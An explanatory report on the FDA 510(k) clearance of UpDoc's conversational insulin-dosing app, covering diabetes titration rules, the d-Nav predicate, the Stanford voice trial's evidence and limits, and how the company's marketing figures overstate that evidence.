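# The FDA clearance of UpDoc's conversational AI for insulin dosing

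## What was announced, and what a reader needs to know first

UpDoc is a prescription smartphone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients report their blood sugar readings by talking or typing, and the app gives them their next insulin dose, calculated from a plan their clinician has set. Its maker, a Californian start-up also called UpDoc, announced on 25 June 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had cleared the app for sale.

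In the press release *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform* (2026), posted by the investor Cathay Innovation, UpDoc described its product as the first "agentic clinical AI platform" with an FDA clearance and the first cleared medical software in which patients interact directly with large language models. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The FDA's published clearance letter and accompanying summary (2025) mention voice and chat but not language models.

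An FDA clearance covers one product for one stated use. UpDoc was presenting a whole platform to hospitals and investors, but the public record shows a clearance only for its insulin function. On the day of the announcement, even specialists could not be sure that it referred to that clearance. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), thought it possible that the release was based on a newer clearance that had not yet been published. A week later, the trade outlet HLTH, in *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), named K253281 as the underlying clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods also connected the announcement with the December letter.

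### Type 2 diabetes and the insulin dose

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body take up glucose, or sugar, from the blood. *Efficacy of Insulin Titration Driven by SMS in Improving Glycemic Control* describes two problems in type 2 diabetes. The body becomes less sensitive to insulin, partly because of obesity, and the beta cells of the pancreas gradually lose their capacity to produce it. That decline begins before blood glucose is high enough for anyone to notice. Most patients start on other drugs. *Current treatment for diabetes* reports that many eventually need insulin as well because the disease progresses, but that hesitation by patients and doctors often delays the first injection.

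Clinicians track diabetes with two measurements. Fasting blood glucose is measured before the first meal of the day, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and patients can do this at home. HbA1c is a blood test, reported as a percentage, that reflects average glucose over about three months. The typical guideline target is an HbA1c of 6.5 or 7.0 percent, but 7 to 8 percent is acceptable for people who are elderly, have other serious illnesses or are at high risk of severe hypoglycemia.

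The main risk of too much insulin is hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, which can cause shaking, confusion and, at worst, unconsciousness. An excessive dose can put a patient in danger the same night, while the damage that too little insulin does to the eyes, kidneys and nerves develops over years.

Injected insulin also serves two purposes. Basal insulin is long-acting, and patients usually inject it once a day to control glucose between meals and overnight. Mealtime insulin (also called bolus or prandial insulin) acts fast and covers the rise in glucose after eating. Treatment normally begins with basal insulin alone, and fasting glucose readings guide the dose. If fasting glucose reaches its target but HbA1c stays high, the rise after meals is the likely cause, and the clinician may add mealtime insulin, at first before the largest meal only. *Incretin-based injectable strategies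 versus intensified insulin for treatment intensification* lists the drawbacks of adding mealtime insulin as more injections, more glucose checks, harder dose adjustments, weight gain and a greater risk of hypoglycemia.

Nobody can tell in advance how much insulin a person needs, so the clinician starts with a low dose and raises it in steps until glucose reaches the target, which is called titration. *From guidelines to practice*, a paper by Egyptian specialists, describes a typical schedule in which the patient starts basal insulin at a daily dose of 10 units, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight, and adds 2 to 4 units once or twice a week until fasting glucose is between 80 and 130 mg/dL.

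In ordinary care the steps come much further apart. *Impact of a Novel Insulin Management Service on Non-insulin Pharmaceutical Expenses* reports that clinicians usually adjust insulin at outpatient visits every 90 to 180 days. A patient who starts at 10 units and turns out to need 30 is ten 2-unit steps away from the right dose. At one step a week, the patient gets there in ten weeks. At one step per visit, it takes about two and a half years if the visits are 90 days apart, and nearly five years if they are 180 days apart. A doctor can take a bigger step at a visit, but that can cause hypoglycemia if no one checks the readings that follow, so cautious doctors keep the dose lower.

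A person's need for insulin also varies considerably over time, so a dose that was right at one appointment may be wrong by the next. In clinical trials, the gains from frequent titration lasted only as long as the adjustments continued.

Doctors also put off treatment changes they could make, which the literature calls clinical inertia. *Open questions on basal insulin therapy in T2D*, a consensus exercise among diabetes experts, estimates that inertia affects up to a third of patients who need stronger treatment. One analysis it discusses found the longest delays before starting insulin in patients whose HbA1c was borderline or had risen by less than 0.6 percentage points between visits. These patients don't look bad enough at any one visit to prompt a change. The panel also agreed that doses left too low may contribute to treatment failure.

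The titration rules need only a fasting reading, a target and a little addition, and connected insulin pens already run simple versions of them. But *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* describes the rules as underused, because those that worked in trials are hard to apply in everyday practice. Somebody has to collect the readings, calculate the dose every few days, notice when the patient feels unwell and pass on the new dose. Software can do this work without artificial intelligence, and some did so years before UpDoc added language models.

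### How the FDA lets a device onto the market

An app that tells patients how much insulin to take counts as a medical device under American law, even if it has no hardware of its own. Such an app is called software as a medical device (SaMD). The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* page defines this as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, a definition it takes from an international forum of regulators.

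The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Its consumer guide gives elastic bandages and tongue depressors as examples of Class I, dialysis equipment and many catheters of Class II, and mechanical heart valves of Class III. UpDoc is in Class II, the moderate-risk class. Most Class I devices need no FDA review before sale. All other devices have three main routes to market.

Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to Class III devices. The manufacturer must show with scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Only devices that pass this test are "FDA approved".

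Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it, as the FDA explains in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* page, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia.

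A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the system. This makes the route quick for modest variations on a known product. It also means that a doctor can learn from a clearance how a device compares with its predicate, but may learn very little about what happens to patients who use it.

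A low- or moderate-risk product with no predicate can go through De Novo classification. The FDA judges it as a new type of device and decides which controls it needs. Later products can then use it as a predicate. UpDoc's clearance interested other companies partly because it raised the question of whether medical software with a language model should go through De Novo classification or can use a 510(k).

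"Cleared" and "approved" have different legal meanings. Under the federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces as *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that creates the impression of approval commits misbranding. UpDoc used only "cleared" in its June release. The distinction also matters for evidence, because a 510(k) may include clinical data but often doesn't have to. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reported that of 1,357 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorization, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

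Every clearance comes with indications for use, an FDA-reviewed statement of whom the device is for and what it does. UpDoc's device is for people aged 18 and over diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and it gives them insulin instructions based on their healthcare provider's plan. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds that patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The company must file again to make a major change to the intended use. The indications are the first place to look when comparing a press release with a clearance.

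### Language model, agent and dosing rule

Accounts of UpDoc combine three kinds of software, and an example with an invented patient helps to distinguish them. The patient takes 18 units of basal insulin. The clinician has set a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL and a rule to add 2 units if the average of the last three fasting readings is above the target. The first two readings were 154 and 158. On the third morning the patient says to the phone, "I was one sixty-two today, and I took my eighteen last night."

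A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can hold a conversation and turn free speech or writing into structured data. Here it extracts two facts from the patient's sentence, a fasting glucose of 162 and a last dose of 18 units. It can do this however the patient phrases them, which older voice software with fixed prompts did less well. This flexibility also means that the output can vary and is sometimes wrong.

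Deterministic dosing logic is a set of fixed rules that always gives the same dose for the same inputs. For example, glucose readings of 154, 158 and 162 average 158, which is above 130, so the dose goes from 18 to 20 units. Engineers can test each branch of the rule before a patient relies on it. A developer could instead ask the language model for the dose directly. The model might well produce 20, but there is no comparable guarantee that it would follow the same rule for the next patient or the next morning.

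An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a series of actions toward a goal. In the example, the agent would ask for the reading each morning, save the answer, apply the dosing rule, tell the patient the new dose, and alert the clinic if the patient reported fainting. The agent can do all this without making any treatment decisions, because the clinician set the target and the rule beforehand. But people also use "agent" for a system that would set the target itself or replace the insulin with another drug. Calling software "agentic" therefore doesn't specify how much of the treatment it decides, and much of the argument over UpDoc is about that.

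The law firm Steptoe writes in *The Weekly Inference* that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose. The FDA record directly supports the claim about dosing, since the agency requires every change made under the pre-authorized change plan to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The claim about the language model rests on the company's public statements.

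The language model can still cause harm when fixed rules calculate the dose. If the patient had said "sixty-two" and the software had recorded 162, the rule would have been applied correctly to the wrong number, adding 2 units for a person who needs sugar immediately. Innolitics therefore places the greatest risk of such a design in the step where the model extracts the facts and passes them on, rather than in the calculation.

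### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

The Stanford trial behind the company began a little over five years before the June announcement. Innolitics compiled most of the dates up to the announcement, and the review dates come from the FDA database. The last two events on the list are from September 2026, when UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it, and *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reported the clearance of another insulin-dosing app.

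| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2021 | Stanford researchers begin a randomized trial of voice-based software for basal insulin |
| 1 December 2022 | The trial ends |
| 1 December 2023 | The medical journal *JAMA Network Open* publishes the results |
| January 2024 | UpDoc launches publicly; trade press reports that its technology uses several LLMs |
| 18 March 2025 | A US patent on a voice-based diabetes management system appears, the first of several in UpDoc's history |
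| 29 September 2025 | The FDA receives UpDoc's 510(k) submission, K253281 |
| 23 December 2025 | The FDA clears UpDoc |
| 13 January 2026 | UpDoc V1.0 appears in the public database of device identifiers |
| 2 June 2026 | The American Diabetes Association announces an investment in UpDoc |
| 25 June 2026 | UpDoc announces the clearance, $18 million in seed funding to date and initial deployments at health systems |
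| 9 September 2026 | UpDoc announces that ARPA-H has selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system |
| 30 September 2026 | Trade press reports the 510(k) clearance of DreaMed's MODI, which adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject |

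## Dose-adjusting software before language models, 2019 to 2023

UpDoc grew out of a small trial at Stanford University in which a smart speaker told people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The speaker's software had no language model and followed a dosing rule that doctors had published for their own use. A commercial product called d-Nav, later the predicate for UpDoc's clearance, was already adjusting insulin by rule, also without a language model.

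### A dosing rule that fits on a page

*Consensus Statement by the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists* (Garber, Handelsman and colleagues, 2020) contains the rule that the Stanford team turned into software. The association (AACE) wrote it jointly with the American College of Endocrinology. A chart from AACE (2020) summarizes the part on basal insulin in a few lines.

Patients whose HbA1c is below 8 percent start with 0.1 to 0.2 units of basal insulin a day per kilogram of body weight. Those above 8 percent start with 0.2 to 0.3 units per kilogram. The dose then changes every two to three days until fasting glucose is below 110 mg/dL without hypoglycemia. The clinician can add a fixed 2 units each time or let the size of the step depend on the reading:

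| Glucose reading (mg/dL) | Change to the total daily dose |
|---|---|
| Fasting, above 180 | Add 20 percent |
| Fasting, 140 to 180 | Add 10 percent |
| Fasting, 110 to 139 | Add 1 unit |
| Below 70 | Cut by 10 to 20 percent |
| Below 40 | Cut by 20 to 40 percent |

A hypothetical patient who weighs 90 kilograms and has an HbA1c of 9 percent starts at 18 units. A fasting reading of 190 raises the dose by 20 percent, to 22 units after rounding. Three days later, a reading of 165 raises it by 10 percent, to 24. Readings of 150 and then 125 bring it to 26 and 27 units, and a reading of 104 leaves it unchanged. The increases take about two weeks. If a reading of 64 follows, the dose drops to between 22 and 24 units.

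A clinician who kept to the schedule would have to review every patient 18 to 28 times in eight weeks. These reviews don't require a physical examination or a new diagnosis, and a computer can do them at almost no extra cost per patient.

The chart has to be made more specific before software can follow it. The chart gives a range of 10 to 20 percent for cutting the dose after a low reading, but software needs one number. Someone also has to decide whether a single morning's reading is enough to raise the dose, how to round, and what to do when the patient skipped the previous night's injection. If glucose is high because the patient missed a dose, raising the dose would be unsafe.

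AACE updated its guidance in 2026, according to Guideline Central (2026), and the new version has its own section on starting and titrating insulin. The 2020 chart, which supplied the rule for the Stanford trial, is therefore no longer the association's current advice.

### d-Nav

On 4 February 2019, the FDA cleared the d-Nav System, made by Hygieia of Livonia, Michigan. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System* (2019), describes a phone app for patients and a website for clinicians. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting dose and one of four treatment plans, which range from basal insulin alone to mealtime insulin with carbohydrate counting. The patient types in glucose readings, or links a meter that sends them, and the app gives the next dose.

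d-Nav lowers a dose faster than it raises one. A single low reading can bring a reduction by the next day. An increase depends on a week's average for that time of day and comes at most once a week, which is slower than the AACE schedule. Most changes stay within 20 percent of the current dose. The app stops adjusting if the patient strays too far from the recommended doses, or if the total daily dose passes a limit that the prescriber has set.

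Within those limits, the app sends new doses to the patient without the prescriber approving each one. So almost seven years before the FDA cleared UpDoc, a cleared product was changing insulin doses on its own, under a plan a clinician had chosen. Hygieia's submission contained software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical trial data.

*Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management* (Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues, 2019), published 18 days after the clearance, reports a randomized trial of an older form of d-Nav, a handheld device with a built-in glucose meter. Patients measured their glucose with it before each injection and received a recommended dose, according to Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019).

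The trial ran at diabetes centers in Detroit, Minneapolis and Des Moines. The researchers enrolled people aged 21 to 70 whose HbA1c was between 7.5 and 11 percent and whose insulin regimen had not changed for three months. They excluded anyone with severe heart, liver or kidney impairment, or with more than two severe hypoglycemic events in the previous year. They assigned 93 people to d-Nav plus support from health professionals and 88 to that support alone. Over six months, both groups had three face-to-face visits and four phone calls.

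Average HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point from 8.7 percent in the d-Nav group, and by 0.3 points from 8.5 percent in the control group. Both groups had 0.29 hypoglycemic events per person per month. Medicine Matters' *d-Nav system helps people with type 2 diabetes optimize insulin doses* (2019) reports that three d-Nav patients and two control patients had a severe event, defined as one requiring another person's help. The share of patients with an HbA1c below 8 percent rose from 23 to 62 percent in the d-Nav group and from 32 to 33 percent in the control group.

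The insulin doses explain most of this. d-Nav changed a patient's dose 1.1 times a week on average, and roughly one change in six or seven was a reduction. By the end of the trial, the d-Nav group's average dose had risen by 61 percent, from 0.77 to 1.24 units per kilogram a day. The control group's rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, even though those patients were in regular contact with a diabetes specialist team, according to *Automated frequent insulin dosage titrations to enhance therapy effectiveness*, a conference abstract on the same trial. The extra insulin brought more weight gain, 2.3 percent with d-Nav compared with 0.7 percent without.

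Because everyone received the seven contacts, the trial can't show how d-Nav performs without them. Mark Evans and Rajna Golubic of the University of Cambridge made this point in a commentary that Medicine Matters quotes. They wrote that many clinics would struggle to provide that much human contact if the device needs it to work. They also asked whether automated titration would cause more hypoglycemia in people already at high risk of it, some of whom the trial had excluded.

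Evidence from outside the trial is weaker. NICE, the British health guidance body, reviewed three UK studies in *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022). None had a comparison group, and Hygieia paid for all three. In the largest, HbA1c fell from 9.4 to 7.1 percent in 246 people followed for an average of 2.8 years, but the researchers had selected people who stayed with the service. NICE also noted that all three studies used the handheld device, so none tested whether the phone app works as well.

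A dosing rule can help only patients who can get their readings into it. In one of the British studies, 28 of the 122 participants dropped out, 19 of them for reasons related to not being able to use the device correctly.

### The Stanford voice trial

The Stanford team hoped speech would make this easier, especially for older patients. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports their trial, called Managing Insulin with Voice AI, or MIVA. The researchers wrote the software between June 2020 and February 2021 and ran it on an Amazon smart speaker through the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon took no part in the study.

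Before the patient began using the speaker, their clinician used a web portal to choose a starting dose, a target range for fasting glucose and instructions for changing the dose. Once a day, the patient said "Alexa, check in with clinical trial." In a conversation of about two minutes, the speaker asked for the fasting reading and recent insulin use, then told the patient what dose to take. Its replies included "OK, keep doing what you're doing" (Flynn, 2024, *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes*). The program also had emergency procedures for very low and very high glucose.

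Nayak and colleagues describe the program as "rules based and deterministic". Alexa handled the speech, and the AACE rule determined the dose using the clinician's settings. They state that the technology was not designed to let the AI decide the titration independently. They mention large language models only in the discussion, as a promising recent development. The absence of these models from the program is unsurprising, because the trial ended on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI announced ChatGPT.

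At four Stanford primary care clinics, the researchers recruited adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start once-daily basal insulin or have their dose adjusted. They screened 330 people and randomized 39, of whom 32 completed enrollment, 16 in each group. Their average age was 55 and their average HbA1c was 9.6 percent, well above the usual targets.

The comparison group received usual care, in which clinicians changed the insulin dose. Its members also got a smart speaker, but it only reminded them each day to log their glucose and insulin online. Both groups took part for eight weeks.

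The main outcome was the time to an optimal insulin dose, which the researchers defined as the number of days until a patient's three-day average fasting glucose reached the target. Half of the voice group reached the target within 15 days. Fewer than half of the usual-care group ever did, so that group's median was more than 56 days. The other results follow, with 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each difference.

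| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice program | Usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin adherence, from logs | 82.9% | 50.2% | 32.7 points (8.0 to 57.4) |
| Patients reaching glycemic control | 81.3% (13 of 16) | 25.0% (4 of 16) | 56.3 points (21.4 to 91.1) |
| Change in fasting glucose, mg/dL | -45.9 | +23.0 | -68.9 (-107.1 to -30.7) |
| Change in diabetes distress, 20-point scale | -1.9 | +1.7 | -3.6 (-6.8 to -0.4) |
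| Dose adjustments per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| Non-severe hypoglycemia | 11 episodes | 10 episodes | Not reported |
| Diabetes-related visits per patient | 1.3 | 1.3 | Not reported |

The software lowered the dose after each of the 11 episodes of hypoglycemia in the voice group. Neither group had a severe episode. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on two other surveys, which covered attitudes toward health technology and toward taking medication.

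The program mostly ran without help. Eleven of the 16 patients had no contact with the research team after enrollment, and the other five got in touch with technical questions. Clinicians intervened once for each of four patients. For three of them, they changed a setting such as the target range or the maximum dose, and for the fourth they raised the dose themselves.

### How much the trial can support

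The confidence intervals are wide because the groups were tiny. The true gain in glycemic control could be anywhere from 21 to 91 percentage points. The researchers had planned for 32 participants, based on the d-Nav trial and an expectation that 84 percent of the voice group and 40 percent of the control group would reach the target. A trial that small can detect a very large effect, and this one did, but it can't estimate the effect's size precisely.

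The analysis also leaves out seven people who had been randomized. The paper calls it "intent-to-treat", which normally means counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, but it counts only the 32 who finished enrolling. If four of the seven had been in the voice group and missed the target, and the other three had been in the usual-care group and reached it, the result would be 65 percent against 37 percent, half the published gap. The voice group still comes out ahead under this deliberately harsh assumption. In their systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) rated the trial as having "some concerns" for bias because of these exclusions.

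Everyone knew which group they were in. This matters more than it would have with laboratory measurements, because the patients reported their own readings and injections. The researchers used medical records only when readings were missing.

Adherence is the result most vulnerable to this. One group answered a daily spoken question about insulin, while the other had to fill in an online form. A patient who injected every night but gave up on the form would look like one who had stopped taking insulin, and Nayak and colleagues say they could not tell the two apart. The spread of the usual-care group's scores suggests that this happened. They averaged 50.2 percent with a standard deviation of 43.0, which is close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores spread that widely must lie mostly near the two ends, with some people logging nearly everything and others nearly nothing.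 The 32.7-point gap between the groups therefore measures some mixture of taking insulin and recording it.

Missing logs also affect the safety comparison. People in the voice group reported 11 episodes of hypoglycemia and logged data on 50 of 56 days on average. The usual-care group reported 10, but its records were much patchier, so the real number may have been higher. The absence of severe hypoglycemia in 16 people is weak reassurance, because a group of that size would have about a one-in-twenty chance of having no cases even if the true risk were 17 percent over eight weeks.

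The comparison group's fasting glucose rose by 23.0 mg/dL, which accounts for a third of the 68.9-point difference between the groups. The rise may be partly chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.6 to a rise of 54.6, and only 14 of the 16 participants had logged enough readings to count. Nayak and colleagues concede that it could have made the program look better than it is. The voice group's fall of 45.9 mg/dL, with an interval from 21.5 to 70.4, is a more cautious figure for the change in people who used the software, but without a comparison there is no way to separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed when they joined a trial.

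The same caution applies to distress. The participants had volunteered to try a voice assistant for insulin, but half of them got a daily reminder to fill in a form instead. In that group, distress rose and opinions of health technology worsened, perhaps partly because they were disappointed.

Eight weeks is too short to assess HbA1c, which reflects about three months of glucose, so the trial used fasting readings. The software also uses fasting readings to adjust doses. The trial therefore shows that the software improved the readings it targets, but not what happened to glucose during the rest of the day. The d-Nav trial provides much stronger evidence on this point because its main outcome was HbA1c, it followed patients for six months, and it had more than five times as many patients.

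The participants were also a narrow group, all English speakers who attended Stanford clinics. Nayak and colleagues present the daily check-in as needing no smartphone or computer, and they expect voice to help patients with little digital experience. But a copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2021) and Stanford Health Care's notice, *Managing Insulin With a Voice AI*, both list people without a smartphone or a stable home internet connection among those excluded, so the people with most to gain from a simple speaker could not join.

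The registry entry also dates from October 2021, more than six months after the first participant enrolled. Registering a trial in advance lets readers check that nobody chose the outcomes after looking at the data. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the late registration removes that safeguard from an open-label trial.

The study's first two authors, Nayak and Sharif Vakili, had a stake in the technology's success. By 19 January 2024, seven weeks after publication, Stanford's news office was reporting that they had founded UpDoc to sell a platform based on the idea. The university's Clinical Excellence Research Center paid for the study, and the center's co-director, Kevin Schulman, led it. Such ties are common in this field. Israel Hodish, who co-authored the d-Nav trial, lists Hygieia as an affiliation in Hodish (2018), *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*, though the US National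 Institutes of Health funded that trial. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the Stanford result. Rodrigues and colleagues searched the literature up to 24 July 2026, and MIVA is the only trial of a conversational system among the seven they included.

### Frequent titration or voice

The two MIVA groups differed in at least two ways. One group talked to a speaker and had its insulin adjusted between four and five times as often as the other. The trial had no third group that used the same dosing rule by typing, so it can't separate the effects of these two differences, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge. They name frequent titration and adherence to the protocol as the main causes of the improvement.

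Figures from within the voice group fit the explanation that the dose adjustments lowered patients' glucose. The 13 patients who reached the target checked in on 54 of 56 days and had 8.2 adjustments each. Going by the whole group's averages, the other three checked in on about 33 days and had between three and four adjustments. Three patients are too few to prove anything, and whatever kept them from checking in may also have kept their glucose high.

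Better evidence comes from an older trial that used no voice software. In *The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention (MITI) for Insulin Adjustment*, Levy, Moynihan and colleagues (2015) studied patients at Bellevue, a large public hospital in New York City. Most had no health insurance, and their average HbA1c was 11.7 percent. Each weekday morning they received an automated text message requesting their fasting glucose. Once a week a nurse reviewed the replies, consulted a titration rule and phoned the patient with a new dose.

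Within 12 weeks, 88 percent of these patients reached their optimal dose, against 37 percent in usual care. Those who reached it took a median of three weeks. The figures are close to MIVA's 81 and 25 percent, but Bellevue's criterion was easier to meet because it required only one fasting reading between 80 and 130 mg/dL. Bellevue's patients answered 84 percent of the text messages, and MIVA's patients logged data on 89 percent of days, so if speech made people more willing to report than texting did, the difference was probably modest.

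The rule seems to work whoever applies it. In an Italian trial, *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia*, patients who adjusted their own basal insulin at least weekly with a nurse's help did about as well as patients whose physicians adjusted it. *Web-Based, Algorithm-Guided Insulin Titration in Insulin-Treated Type 2 Diabetes* followed 25 people who used a web tool, and their HbA1c fell from 8.6 to 7.4 percent in 24 weeks. However, that study had no control group. The daily insulin dose rose by only 8 percent, so something besides extra insulin probably helped, perhaps the closer attention people pay to their diabetes during a study, a benefit that MIVA's voice group also had.

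The review by Rodrigues and colleagues covers seven randomized trials, five in type 1 diabetes and two in type 2. The second type 2 trial tested a machine-learning system that recommended insulin doses for 149 hospital patients in China. In the comparison group, senior endocrinologists adjusted the insulin. Over five days the two groups did about equally well, spending 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6 percent with the doctors. When experts on a hospital ward are already attending to the dose, software has little room to improve it. MIVA, by contrast, compared its program with care in which the dose changed 1.6 times in eight weeks.

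In two of the type 1 trials, more sophisticated dosing software did not significantly improve glucose control by itself either. Both trials compared an ordinary calculator for mealtime insulin with an adaptive one that learned from earlier meals. In one of them, patients accepted 79 percent of the adaptive calculator's meal doses and 94 percent of the ordinary one's.

Rodrigues and colleagues attribute MIVA's benefit to more frequent titration but say that closer monitoring and engagement may also have contributed. They conclude that AI has not consistently outperformed expert clinicians. They rated only one of the seven trials, the Chinese one, at low risk of bias.

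The d-Nav trial isn't among the seven. The review leaves out systems that rely only on fixed rules, which would explain why the trial is absent. MIVA also used a fixed rule for dosing, but it qualified because it had a conversational interface. *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, an article on the ethics of these tools, calls d-Nav an AI-based titration platform. The AI label depends on who is applying it and is a poor guide to what the software does for patients. Both programs collected readings and applied a rule within limits that a clinician had set.

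On this evidence, most of MIVA's effect probably came from changing the dose often. The voice interface supported this by collecting a reading from the patient nearly every day without a nurse having to ask. That could save labor, since Bellevue's method needed a nurse to check messages every weekday and make calls every week, and a clinic with thousands of patients on insulin may not have a nurse to spare. However, the Stanford trial did not measure labor.

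### The figures in UpDoc's marketing

When UpDoc began selling its platform, it quantified these benefits on an undated company page, *Augmenting clinical care with AI*, which promises a "65% increase in medication adherence" and a "3x improvement in chronic disease management metrics". The page cites no source beside either figure, but both match the Stanford trial. Adherence of 82.9 percent is 1.65 times 50.2 percent. The share of patients who reached glycemic control, 81.3 percent, is 3.25 times 25.0 percent.

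The arithmetic is right, but the wording makes the results sound broader than they were. "Increase" suggests that patients took more of their medication after they started using the product, but the trial did not measure adherence beforehand. It compared two groups, whose adherence differed by 33 percentage points. The "3x" figure comes from 13 people reaching the target in one group and four in the other. It covers only fasting glucose in type 2 diabetes, while the page refers to chronic disease in general. Both ratios are also large partly because the comparison group did so badly. If half of that group had reached the target, the same 13 successes would have been a "1.6x improvement".

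A third promise is "5x the amount of clinical delivery with the same labor", which the paper doesn't support. Nayak and colleagues did not record how long clinicians spent setting up treatment plans, looking at the portal or answering patients, and they did not test how many patients one clinician could look after. The nearest ratio in the paper is 7.3 dose adjustments against 1.6, or 4.6 times as many for the same number of visits. If the figure comes from that ratio, it reflects only insulin adjustments, and a clinic's capacity depends on much more. Hygieia similarly claimed that clinics using d-Nav could support more patients without extra appointments, but NICE found no published evidence for this.

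The Stanford news release also went beyond the paper. Flynn wrote that patients in the voice group "needed far fewer doctor's appointments", but both groups averaged 1.3 visits. Flynn also credited the platform with being the first to enable "remote patient intervention", the team's term for software that changes treatment at a distance instead of only monitoring it. d-Nav had already been sending patients new insulin doses for years. The paper claims only that, as far as its authors knew, this was the first use of voice-based conversational AI to titrate a medication.

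UpDoc also promises "superior safety" on its page, but the Stanford trial had 11 episodes of hypoglycemia in one group and 10 in the other. The page lists a "Multi-LLM Conversational Interface" among the platform's features, which no patient in the trial used.

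## How language models were added, 2023 to 2025

The trade outlet DHInsights reports that UpDoc was founded three months after the Stanford trial ended, which would be around March 2023, about when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. UpDoc's founders, Sharif Vakili and Ashwin Nayak, are Stanford physicians. Vakili, the chief executive, practices primary care and had spent seven years at the venture capital firm Polaris Partners, which later led a funding round for UpDoc. Nayak, the chief technology officer, is an AI researcher and software developer. In a Stanford Medicine interview, Nayak said a Stanford program completed in 2022 made the move into industry possible.

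### From monitoring to intervention

Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, an article by one of UpDoc's investors, traces the idea for the company to Vakili's frustration with remote patient monitoring, in which patients measure their blood sugar, blood pressure or weight at home and send the readings to a clinic. In 2020, as companies selling such programs multiplied, Vakili was working as an investor and seeing patients two half-days a week. American billing codes let the companies bill for collecting 16 days of data, whether or not anyone changed a treatment because of it, and Vakili could find nobody who could explain when a physician needs 16 days of data. Some companies enrolled patients without telling the patients' own doctors. Vakili says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that this happened with some of his patients.

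Under remote monitoring, a week of high glucose readings goes unreviewed until someone at the clinic has time to look at it. Vakili and Nayak called their alternative "remote patient intervention", in which software applies the doctor's instructions to the readings and tells the patient the new dose. One of the trial's authors described this to Healio (2023) as making a clinical decision in real time while "following a physician-prescribed protocol".

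By 2026 Vakili was defining the term as monitoring data that a "clinical AI" acts on to deliver care under a physician's direction. In this usage, AI is clinical when it does something that once required an encounter with a licensed clinician, such as starting or stopping a drug, changing a dose or delivering a follow-up test. Oxeon reports that Vakili's shorthand for this is anything that a resident, but not a medical student, can sign an order for.

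Neither definition requires a language model. The Alexa program in the trial delivered remote patient intervention using fixed prompts and a fixed rule, and d-Nav would also qualify if its dosing rule counts as AI. Language models came later, as a better way of talking to patients.

### The January 2024 launch

UpDoc announced itself publicly on 4 January 2024. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described an AI assistant paired with a smartphone app, which patients would activate by saying "Hey, UpDoc". Eli Lilly, the Mayo Clinic and Oxeon had invested alongside Polaris. The company planned to introduce the tool later that year at Stanford and at UCSF Health, the University of California's health system in San Francisco, but it did not announce its initial deployments until June 2026. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that UpDoc had been "in stealth for years".

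Fox reported in the original Healthcare IT News article, *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers*, that the technology used several large language models, including GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Google Cloud's "MedLM and Vertex AI models". MedLM was a family of Google models tuned for medicine. Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for running models, so the name doesn't identify a particular one. Fox does not explain which model did what, or why UpDoc needed more than one.

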